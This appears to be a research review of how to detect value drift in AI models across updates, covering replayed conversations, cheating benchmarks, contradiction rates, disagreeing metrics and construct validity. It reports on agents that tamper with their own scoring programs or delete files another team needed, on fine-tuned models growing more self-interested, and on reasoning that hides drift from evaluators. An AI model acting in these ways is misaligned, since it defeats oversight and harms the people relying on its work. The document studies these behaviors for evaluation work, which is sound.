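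For tracking drift, replaying the same conversations has an advantage over watching live traffic because it keeps the users' messages fixed. Misbehavior rates typically varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts during that time complicate the comparison. A rise in misbehavior in live traffic after an update may therefore have another cause. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5% of them as evaluations, about the same share as for real traffic, compared with 99% or more of the traditional tests.

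Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used for training. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

Replay can't reliably detect the rarest failures, however. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues counted on finding a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure known behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, so OpenAI still uses targeted tests. If a test produces a failure, evaluators know that the failure is possible, and reading the output may reveal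 what triggers it. They can then look for that trigger in real traffic to estimate how common the failure is.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

Some unwanted behavior is common. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Its metric is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

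A few dozen runs would be enough to tell a rate of 62.8% from one of 8.0%. The low rates are much less certain, since each variant of a scenario ran only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its predecessor, Opus 5, cheated in 14.1%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear. If the next version cheated in 2% of runs, it would be hard to tell whether its behavior had changed.

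An average over scenarios can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs might cheat occasionally in many scenarios, or it might cheat in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. An evaluator would want to know which, because in the second case the model may be unsafe for one kind of work.

The cheating rate counts minor and serious cheating alike. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An update that removed harmless shortcuts but made deletions like this more common could lower the cheating rate while increasing the damage. Because Gray Swan chose the scenarios, the rates don't measure how often these agents cheat in their customers' work.

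### Watching averages or tails

The main argument for averages is that they need far less data. If scores in the opening example have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting the rise from 8.9 to 9.1 takes about 400 conversations per version, compared with 29,000 for the rise in severe failures. An evaluator can therefore check the average after every update. The average also describes what nearly all users experience.

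Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that updates may not shift all of a model's behavior together, so an average may be a poor substitute for measuring the tail. They forecast how many queries would exceed a dangerous threshold by fitting a line to the ten highest scores among the test queries, and these forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A baseline that fit a bell curve to all the scores was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. Typical queries were therefore a poor guide to the worst ones, even for a single model. An average would be an even poorer guide after an update that changed the two differently.

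The choice of metric should depend on how much harm one failure does. The average is a reasonable main metric for a trait like excessive flattery, where the harm builds up over many mildly bad replies. For help with a weapon or encouragement of suicide, no gain in average quality makes up for 400 more failures a day, so the rate of such failures has to be a separate condition for release. That condition should limit the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results, because a small enough test will find no failures in almost any model. To rule out more than one failure in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent conversations without a failure, or a more efficient estimation method.

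## Contradiction rates as an early warning

The metrics discussed so far detect drift once a model's behavior has changed. A *contradiction rate*, the share of pairs of answers that conflict with each other, might detect it sooner, but there is almost no direct evidence for this, and several experiments count against it. The idea is plausible because a model being trained away from an old position might start to contradict itself while its average stance still looks the same. A developer who noticed in time could stop the training.

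### Ways to count contradictions

The simplest measure compares repeated answers to one question. If a share *p* of the answers take one side and a share *q* take the other, two independent answers take opposite sides with probability 2*pq*. In the privacy example, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 12% for the original model.

| Version | Two answers take opposite sides | Two answers differ in any way |
|---|---|---|
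| Original | 12% | 54% |
| After update A | 8% | 58% |
| After update B | 24% | 66% |

Update B doubles the rate of opposite answers. Update A lowers it, because a model that answers "neither side" more often has fewer chances to contradict itself. If a "neither side" answer also counts as contradicting an answer that takes a side, Update A makes the model slightly less consistent.

Some researchers instead report a *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the answer changes at least once over several repeats. The flip rate rises sharply with the number of repeats. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has a 40% chance of flipping in 10 repeats and a 64% chance in 20. The chance that any two of its answers disagree is 9.5%, however many repeats the evaluator collects.

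An evaluator can also compare answers across paraphrases, languages or answer formats, but has to allow for conflicts caused by random sampling. Suppose the model always favors privacy under one wording. Under another, it favors privacy 20% of the time, public safety 20% and neither side 60%. Pooled in equal numbers, the answers still split 60% for privacy, 30% for neither side and 10% for public safety. Two answers to the same wording take opposite sides 4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for two answers to different wordings. The difference of 16 percentage points is the effect of wording. If both rates were 12%, wording would not affect how often answers conflict.

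Cyclic preferences are contradictions among three options. Suppose a model chooses *a* over *b* with probability *x*, *b* over *c* with probability *y*, and *c* over *a* with probability *z*. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the study that compared saved copies of models with fitted utilities, gives the probability of a cycle as

*xyz* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)(1 − *z*).

A model that always follows the same cycle scores 100%, while one that chooses at random scores 25%, so a moderate score may reflect indifference. The study draws its triads from adjacent options in the fitted ranking, where near-indifference is most likely.

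Its main measure, *μ-decisiveness*, is the average of |2*P* − 1| over all pairs of options, where *P* is the fitted probability of choosing one over the other. A 50–50 split contributes 0, and a 90–10 split contributes 0.8. Cycles also lower the score, since no set of utilities can reproduce them.

The last kind of contradiction is between a principle and a verdict. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tells a model to follow one school of ethics and gives it cases that differ only slightly. It then translates the replies into logical statements and checks them in pairs for contradictions. It found substantial inconsistency in several leading models, even within a single school. A small change can justify a different verdict, though, so someone has to check that the changes are morally irrelevant.

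### How often models contradict themselves

Early tests suggested that models were too inconsistent to have values at all. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found models to be more consistent than that. The study measured consistency across paraphrases of a question, across related questions on a topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Its inconsistency score was a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that reaches about 0.46 for a complete reversal between two sides.

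Large models were about as consistent as people, or more so. Across related questions on US topics, Llama 3's inconsistency averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers used the probabilities that models gave each option but had only definite answers from people. A model that gives both sides 50% under every wording scores as perfectly consistent, even though two answers sampled from it would conflict half the time.

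The same problem also complicates the finding that base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned Llama 3 was about 60% more inconsistent across related questions than its base model. It was very consistent on women's rights, with an inconsistency score of about 0, but less so on euthanasia, with a score of about 0.4. An average over topics would hide that difference.

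Smaller models can be much less stable. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked four models each question ten times. The table shows flip rates on a questionnaire with a six-point scale and on dilemmas with two possible actions.

| Model | Questionnaire | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
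| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

GLM4-9B changed its answer to every item on the questionnaire and to none of the dilemmas. This may be partly because a six-point scale allows trivial changes, such as from 4 to 5. Mistral-7B never changed a questionnaire answer when the prompt stayed the same, but after minor changes to the prompt it kept its original answer only about 21% of the time. Repeating identical prompts would not have revealed this inconsistency.

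Du and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models' confidence did not always match the stability of their answers, so an evaluator can't replace repeated sampling by asking a model how confident it is.

The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the value preferences of five models in short reactions and in longer answers with varying numbers of arguments. The preferences correlated only weakly between short and long answers, and between long answers of different lengths. Further training to align the models with human preferences made them only modestly more consistent. Disagreement between formats is therefore normal in such models, so an evaluator should look for a change from the old version's rate of disagreement.

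### Contradiction, ambiguity and indifference

A model can give conflicting answers without being incoherent. A question may have two reasonable readings, and the model may pick a different one each time. Answers that seem to conflict may also be compatible, since someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong but not want to ban it. Or the format may force the model to name a preference it doesn't have. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models had to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

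Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions about high-stakes or clear-cut matters, such as whether to drive after four beers, and let models answer in their own words. They sampled 20 replies per question. A judge model then sorted these into groups, separating replies that no single agent could sincerely stand behind. If *pₖ* is the share of replies in group *k*, the incoherence score for a question is the entropy

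*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*.

The entropy of the 20 replies is 0 when all are compatible and about 0.20 nats when one conflicts with the rest. Consistently refusing counts as coherent, as does always saying that the question is unclear.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code or slanted answers about economics, scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. The two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a math test, so their contradictions may partly reflect general damage. But most of the others lost no math ability and still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models.

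Using the judge to group the replies is important. When Graham and colleagues grouped them by embedding distance instead, they got an average of 6.3 groups per question, compared with 1.5 when they used the judge. Most of the extra groups presumably reflected differences in wording.

This method rarely counts harmless variation as incoherence, but it may miss mild contradictions. By design, it also excludes the contested questions where values are most likely to drift. An evaluator who wants to include those could add a neutral option and ask the model how it understood the question. Comparing versions within each context, as with fitted utilities, keeps legitimate differences, such as different advice to a child and an adult, from counting as contradictions.

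### Does contradiction rise first?

When a model answers a single question repeatedly, the contradiction rate gives little early warning of drift. If the model must choose between two sides and picks one with probability *p*, two replies contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the rate can't change unless the average stance does. The rate can change by a larger proportion, though. When support falls from 95% to 90%, the contradiction rate rises from 9.5% to 18%. This rise looks more alarming than the fall in support, but it adds no evidence because both measures are calculated from the same replies.

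The rate also peaks in the middle of a change. If a model moves from 90% support to 90% opposition, its contradiction rate rises from 18% to 50%, then falls back to 18%. Comparing only the first and last versions would show no rise in contradictions, even though the model had reversed its position.

When some answers are neutral, the contradiction rate can rise before the average preference moves. If the privacy example went from 60% privacy, 30% neutral and 10% public safety to 70%, 10% and 20%, privacy would still be 50 points ahead of public safety, while the chance of two opposite answers would rise from 12% to 28%. But the total variation distance between the two distributions would be 0.20, so an ordinary divergence metric would detect the change at the same time. Contradictions between wordings can also rise while the average over wordings stays the same, and comparing versions separately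 under each wording would reveal that.

The idea of such warnings comes from the study of complex systems such as ecosystems. As some of these systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, so their fluctuations grow and last longer (*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reviews the theory). The analogy with language models is weak because a saved copy of a model does not change between separate conversations, so differences between its answers come from random sampling and not from slow recovery. Even where the theory applies, the signal can stay hidden until very near the tipping point if the observed quantity is not aligned with the direction in which the system is about to move (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, 2026). A steady contradiction rate on questions about privacy would likewise be weak evidence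 about whether honesty is about to change.

A direct test of whether contradictions rise before average stances move needs contradiction rates and average stances from many copies of a model saved during training, and very little evidence of this kind has been published. Bhatia and colleagues come closest, but they averaged each saved copy's replies and tracked only stances. Their five replies per question give ten pairs to compare, or 5,500 pairs per copy over the whole battery, which would be enough for a first test.

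In the WildChat run, the shift on immigration was nearly complete after 9% of the training phase, which suggests that any warning would be short. The run saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so an earlier rise in contradictions could easily have happened between two copies.

Instability can also be a sign of past change. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some copies of Llama-3.1-8B leaned Republican after both stages of training. Telling these copies to switch sides flipped only 2% of their answers. The same instruction flipped 39% of answers in copies that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic after the second. But it flipped only 10% in copies that went from neutral to Republican, so training history doesn't fully explain the instability. An evaluator can't tell from instability alone whether a model's values are about to change or already have.

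### Changes without contradictions, and the reverse

A model can acquire a new value and remain coherent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gave models new tendencies, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, by training them on invented documents that describe an AI with that tendency. Researchers usually train a finished chat model this way. The study's alternative, *grafting*, is to train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting parameter changes to the chat model. The table shows μ-decisiveness, multiplied by 100.

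| Model | Before | Trained after chat training began | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 61.3 | 31.9 to 44.2 | 63.4 |

The grafted OLMo model lost no decisiveness, so monitoring for incoherence would have missed its new concern for animals. It expressed that concern less strongly than the directly trained model (42 against 57 on a 100-point rubric), which may explain part of the difference in decisiveness between them. But on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, the two methods produced similar behavior, and decisiveness still fell by only 4 points with grafting, compared with 11 with direct training.

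The study also contains false alarms. Training Qwen3-14B directly on false factual claims cut its decisiveness from 65.3 to 30.6, although it taught the model no new values. In another experiment, researchers grafted the effect of documents about good conduct onto a 120-billion-parameter model. The model's blackmail rate in a test scenario fell from 37% to 1.2%, but its decisiveness also fell, from 62 to 54. A drop in decisiveness therefore doesn't show whether behavior is getting better or worse.

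In *Your model organisms might be fried*, Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw, and found similar drops in almost all of them. They interpret the drops as damage from the training. One commenter accepts that decisiveness may measure something real, but argues that many of these models are still good assistants whose intended quirks are too obvious.

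Among ordinary models, decisiveness tends to rise with capability, though not steadily among the strongest. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a related pattern in the Qwen family, where the values of later and larger models form tighter clusters. It also notes that a model can commit repeatedly to a wrong answer. Whether coherence grows with capability is disputed. One study found that random error made up a larger share of all errors as models grew, but Graham and colleagues found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. If the usual pattern holds, replacing a model with a more capable one will often lower the contradiction rate, whether or not the values change.

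A drop in one kind of contradiction doesn't mean a model is stable in other ways. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments the model itself judged best. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous moral choices in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But in disputes between two people, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell by 3 points.

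The same training made the model less consistent when it compared the quality of two arguments. The share of pairs in which its preference depended on the order of the arguments rose from about 30% to 38.5%. The model would therefore have seemed more stable to someone who measured only its moral choices, and less stable to someone who measured only its judgments of arguments.

A sudden rise in contradictions is still worth investigating, mainly because it can indicate that fine-tuning has damaged a model. Graham and colleagues restored normal coherence in their economics models by mixing harmless data into the slanted data. If the slant remains after such mixing, an ordinary training run could shift a model's politics without a noticeable rise in contradictions.

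## When metrics disagree about the same update

The invented updates A and B each moved 20 of 100 replies away from privacy. The table shows how the metrics covered so far measure the two changes. A minus sign means a decrease from the original model.

| Metric | Update A | Update B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equal |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (original as *P*) | 0.13 bits | 0.19 bits | B |
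| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.033 bits | 0.052 bits | B |
| Wasserstein distance, one step per stance | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Wasserstein distance, using embeddings | 0.06 | 0.01 | A |
| Ranking of privacy and public safety | No change | No change | Equal |
| Fitted utility gap | −0.41 | −1.50 | B |
| Refusal rate, if "neither side" is a refusal | +20 points | 0 | A |
| Judge's score for even-handedness | +0.8 | 0 | A |
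| Judge's score for protecting privacy | −0.6 | −1.2 | B |
| Chance that two answers take opposite sides | −4 points | +12 points | B |

Rates of rare severe behavior are missing because none of these replies is a severe failure.

B is the larger change by six metrics, A is larger by three, and two show no difference. Going by the majority would be a mistake, because all eleven results are calculated from the same three counts per version. Adding another divergence would add no evidence. Collecting more replies would not resolve the disagreement either, because the metrics would still weight the same shifts differently.

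With real updates, the metrics usually also differ in their questions, settings and number of replies, which makes it much harder to tell why they disagree.

### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan applied several metrics to the same updates, which were fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama has no separate reasoning phase. Each version was trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers varied from 0% to 100%.

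Kaplan measured the results in four ways:

- A classifier labeled replies to 180 prompts about self-interest (30 questions in six wordings each). A reply counted as aligned if the model declined to expand its own resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed.
- A model judge scored the same kind of reply from 1 to 7.
- A refusal battery of 35 harmful requests measured how often the model declined.
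- Internal readings measured how far the model's activations had moved in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking.

The table shows changes relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Self-interest drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned replies, so negative numbers mean more self-interested behavior. The internal reading is a percentage of the shift that entirely harmful data produced. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two lowest shares of harmful data.

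| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama self-interest | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

When 75% of the data was harmful, the same Qwen model had drifted by 1 point with reasoning on and by 30 points with it off. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off.

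With reasoning on, the confidence interval ruled out a drift of more than about 3 points, so the small reading was not due to a lack of data. Both readings were right for their settings. A user with reasoning on would have noticed almost no change, but an operator who switched it off to save money would have got a noticeably different model.

When Kaplan let the 75% model reason for at most 256 tokens, most of the drift was hidden, and measured drift fell from 21 points to 5. Filling the reasoning phase with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain. The model apparently wasn't planning to misbehave and then covering it up, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies.

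One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning brings back the effects of the model's original safety training. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help test the first explanation, but Kaplan has not done this.

### What the other metrics found

The judge also missed the hidden drift. With reasoning on, its average score for the 75% model was only 0.02 points below the reference. Kaplan attributes this to a *ceiling*, meaning that replies already score too close to the top of the scale for differences to show. The judge gave 97% of the reference model's replies a 7. Such a reply could become slightly more self-serving and still get a 7, and an improvement could not raise its score.

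The main reason is probably that most of the drift was absent from the replies, so a longer scale would not have revealed much. The ceiling probably mattered less, since the scores had plenty of room to fall and did fall by 0.60 when all the training data was harmful. The classifier also found no clear drift when 75% of the data was harmful. Switching off reasoning revealed more of the drift, and the judge's score then dropped by 1.74.

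The refusal battery had only 35 requests, so it could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. The self-interest battery could detect shifts as small as about 3 to 11 points. For the 75% model with reasoning on, the refusal battery's threshold was about 15 points, so a steady refusal rate would have been weak evidence that the model still refused as before.

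The refusal battery showed a large drift in both models that the self-interest battery did not. Training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Neither model became clearly more self-interested. Llama's share of aligned replies on the self-interest battery fell by 2 points, which is within the noise, and Qwen's rose by 5. These comparisons were not planned, but they fit the known tendency of harmless fine-tuning to weaken refusals.

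The internal readings rose with the share of harmful data, much as Qwen's behavior did with reasoning off. But they were very unspecific, since training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that. Two models trained on the same harmful data with different random seeds also differed by 16% of the full power-seeking shift, so the reading of 20% at the lowest dose is barely distinguishable from variation between training runs.

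A much simpler metric was how often Qwen used up its token limit before answering. The unmodified model almost never ran out, but the correct-advice version did at least once on 30% of prompts and the fully harmful version on 40%. This metric requires no judge and makes it easy to detect that something has changed, but it gives almost no information about what changed.

Kaplan also compared training on risky and prudent financial advice, which gives a real counterpart to updates A and B. For Qwen with reasoning on, training on harmful medical advice cut the share of aligned self-interest replies by 12 points, while training on risky financial advice cut it by only 6. But the judge's score for accepting oversight (being stopped or modified) fell by 0.05 after the medical training and by 0.71 after the financial training. The two metrics rank the damage from the two trainings in opposite order.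 This is weak evidence, since the 6-point drop is marginal and Kaplan treats the oversight results with reasoning on as only suggestive. For Llama, the financial training had the larger effect in all the readings.

### How far these results reach

Kaplan tested two small models on two training topics, in chat conversations only. Most doses had a single training run, so the sudden change at 90% with reasoning on could occur at a different dose in another run. The reasoning-on tests also ran on different servers, whose readings of an unchanged model differed by up to 3 points.

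The procedure may also have hidden some drift. When Qwen ran out of tokens, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again. In a separate experiment that cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% model showed a detectable drift of about 4 points.

Both judges rated the prompts as test-like, with an average score of 6 out of 7. Drift was no smaller on the most test-like prompts, but this does not rule out a model hiding drift on purpose. The experiments also do not show how completely reasoning hides drift in larger models, or whether a company's ordinary updates have similar effects.

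### Real updates with an answer key

The closest evidence from real updates concerns correct answers rather than values. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared signals that might predict a *negative flip*, a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, math and programming.

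The baseline signal was the new version's confidence in its own answer. Sheng and Lu then tested whether other signals improved the prediction, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities and the cosine distance between their internal states on the same text. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a question the new version still answers correctly, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

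No signal was best everywhere, and the most useful one depended on the update even on the same benchmark. Confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the main multiple-choice benchmark, where most other signals added little. On the harder math benchmark, confidence scored only 0.57 to 0.68. Adding the token-level divergence raised the score by 0.06 to 0.09 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. For one of those two, Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, a version of the internal distance raised it by 0.135.

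Combining the signals that compare the two versions rarely helped. Across the 20 pairings of an update with a math or programming benchmark, the combination beat the best single signal by more than 0.01 in four and did worse by more than 0.01 in six. Some test sets were very small, with as few as ten negative flips, so the combined predictor may have fitted chance patterns. The comparison also favors single signals, because Sheng and Lu identified the best one after seeing the results, which an evaluator facing a new update could not do.

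On multiple-choice questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions' answer probabilities seemed to do far better than any other signal. It scored 0.94 to 1.00 when the test included only questions that the old version answered correctly. But on those questions almost any change of answer is a negative flip, so the divergence mostly measures the same thing it is supposed to predict. When the test included all questions, its score dropped to 0.67 to 0.77, because a change from wrong to right can produce as large a divergence as a change from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu therefore report it separately from the other signals.

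The same problem arises with values. A divergence and a count of changed answers will usually agree, but their agreement does not independently confirm that the model's values have changed. Values also have no answer key, which makes it harder to tell which metric did best after an update. If no signal is consistently best even when the correct answers are known, a universal metric for value drift seems unlikely, though the evidence is indirect.

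### The same bias in a different form

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied a preference that persisted when providers replaced their models. Models from five providers acted as investors, reading a startup pitch and deciding whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each run had 5,400 calls. In all 16 runs between September 2025 and October 2026, the models invested more on average in founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua than in founders from three less prestigious universities. Facchini claims only that this premium is a measurable preference, not that it is unfair.

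The table shows how the premium changed between three providers' 2025 models and their successors. The middle column is the difference in average investment, counting a rejection as zero. The last column is *Cohen's d*, which divides that difference by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Original and successor | Premium in euros | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
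| Mistral Large 2411 to 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |

For Gemini, the premium fell by a third in euros but hardly changed in standard deviations. For Mistral, it did not change detectably in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the successor's amounts were much less spread out (a standard deviation of €39,000, down from €106,000). A founder would care about the euros, while someone studying how much a university matters relative to other variation in the model's decisions might prefer standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

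DeepSeek's premium rose by both measures, but its makeup changed. The gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount among funded founders shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two-thirds. The amounts are also not quite comparable, because the successor selected its funded founders differently.

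Whether a model appears to have changed can depend on the analysis. After a year, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, but its premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The fall is statistically significant if every call is treated as independent, but not if the 36 founder names are the independent units, which is the safer assumption for conclusions about founders in general. However, when Facchini tested education, gender, origin and university country together, the overall pattern had changed significantly even with names as the independent units.

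Some of the smaller differences between an original and its successor may come from changes in how providers run their models, or from ordinary variation between runs, rather than from the replacement itself. Facchini measured the originals and successors in the table a year apart and repeated the measurement only once for each current model. In five weeks, the premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name did not change.

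### Finding the cause of a disagreement

These cases suggest five causes of disagreement, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different precision | A refusal battery with 35 requests can miss a 10-point change | Compare the confidence intervals |
| Different aggregation | Mistral's premium is stable in euros but not in standard deviations | Recalculate both summaries from the same replies |
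| Ceiling | Nearly all of the old version's replies score 7 | Look at the spread of the old version's scores |
| Different settings | Qwen drifts with reasoning off but not on | Run both metrics under both settings |
| Different behavior | Correct medical advice lowers refusals but not the self-interest score | Read replies from both batteries |

An evaluator should first check how precise each estimate is, because the metrics may not actually disagree. Suppose one metric shows that the share of aligned replies fell by 12 percentage points, give or take 4, and another shows a fall of 5 points, give or take 15. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the second is compatible with a fall of 12 points.

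Aggregation is also easy to check if the evaluator has saved the replies. For updates A and B, the check needs no new data because every reading in the opening table comes from the same counts. Applying both scoring methods to the same replies also helps. If a classifier and a judge then agree, the original disagreement probably came from the questions or the settings.

The other checks often need new replies. To avoid a ceiling effect, the evaluator has to write questions on which the old version does not already behave almost perfectly. Several causes of disagreement can also act together. For example, reasoning pushed all the Qwen models toward the top of the scale, which left less room for differences between them. It also hid drift that the scale had ample room to show.

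If the metrics still disagree after all these checks, the update has probably changed one kind of behavior and not another. A developer who learns that refusals fell while self-interest stayed the same has a much better idea of what to fix than one who knows only that the model drifted.

### Telling a method from a value

With enough updates, an evaluator can test whether the readings vary with the values being measured or with the methods used. Campbell and Fiske (1959) developed this test for psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They assume that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and correlates all the scores.

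In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, for example, children whom their peers rated as courteous also tended to be rated as honest (a correlation of 0.74). But the peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, which lowers any correlation, but even so the correlation could have been as high as about 0.48. The peer ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy or honesty.

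A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same trait. It has *discriminant validity* if it agrees less with measures of different traits. To check both for value drift, an evaluator would use a model judge and forced choices to measure changes in two values, such as privacy and honesty, over many updates. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Readings compared across updates | Correlation if values dominate | Correlation if methods dominate |
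|---|---|---|
| Same value, different methods | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Different values, same method | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Different values, different methods | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical way to express these criteria. Applied to drift, it could take the form

reading = *a* × change in the value + *b* × effect on the method + noise.

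If the judge gives longer replies higher scores, an update that only makes replies longer will raise the judge's privacy and honesty scores but leave the forced choices unchanged. This is the pattern in the last column.

Kaplan's published results allow a rough version of the test. They include 11 comparisons between differently trained or prompted models, with self-interest scored by both the classifier and the judge. Across these comparisons, the correlations are:

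| Readings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-interest by classifier and by judge | 0.96 |
| Self-interest and harmful requests, both by judge | 0.95 |
| Self-interest and oversight, both by judge | 0.80 |
| Self-interest by classifier, harmful requests by judge | 0.90 |

The two ways of scoring self-interest agree very well. But the judge's self-interest score correlates almost as strongly with its score for harmful requests, so there is little evidence that the metrics distinguish the two dispositions. Using the same scorer is unlikely to fully explain this, since the correlation is still 0.90 when the scorers differ. More likely, the harmful training made the models worse in both respects. Testing discriminant validity requires updates that change one disposition but not the other, as training on correct advice seems to have done. These correlations are only a rough guide because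 many of the 11 comparisons share a model.

The methods should differ as much as possible. Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, not validity. The classifier and the judge are fairly similar, since both are language models reading replies to the same questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison, checking its questionnaire for AI models against both an established personality questionnaire and ratings of 2,500 replies to behavioral prompts. Agreement between the two questionnaires alone would be weak evidence about behavior, since both are self-reports.

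*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the test to 56 AI benchmarks, checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. Tracking drift instead requires correlating changes between versions. The hospital-robot experiment suggested that correlations across unrelated models can be a poor guide to how metrics change together between versions.

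The main obstacle is having too few updates. With 10 independent updates, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the correlation could be due to chance. With 30 updates, the interval is about 0.31 to 0.79. Few outsiders can compare 30 updates of one commercial model, but a developer can use saved copies from separate training runs, and a researcher can fine-tune an open model in many ways.

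The test also requires the evaluator to decide what counts as a method and what counts as a value. Campbell and Fiske note that the distinction depends on the tester's purpose, since a habit of giving socially desirable answers is a nuisance in one study and the subject of another. Hedging is similar. The larger embedding distance for update A reflects real drift if the evaluator counts willingness to take sides as a value, and only style otherwise.

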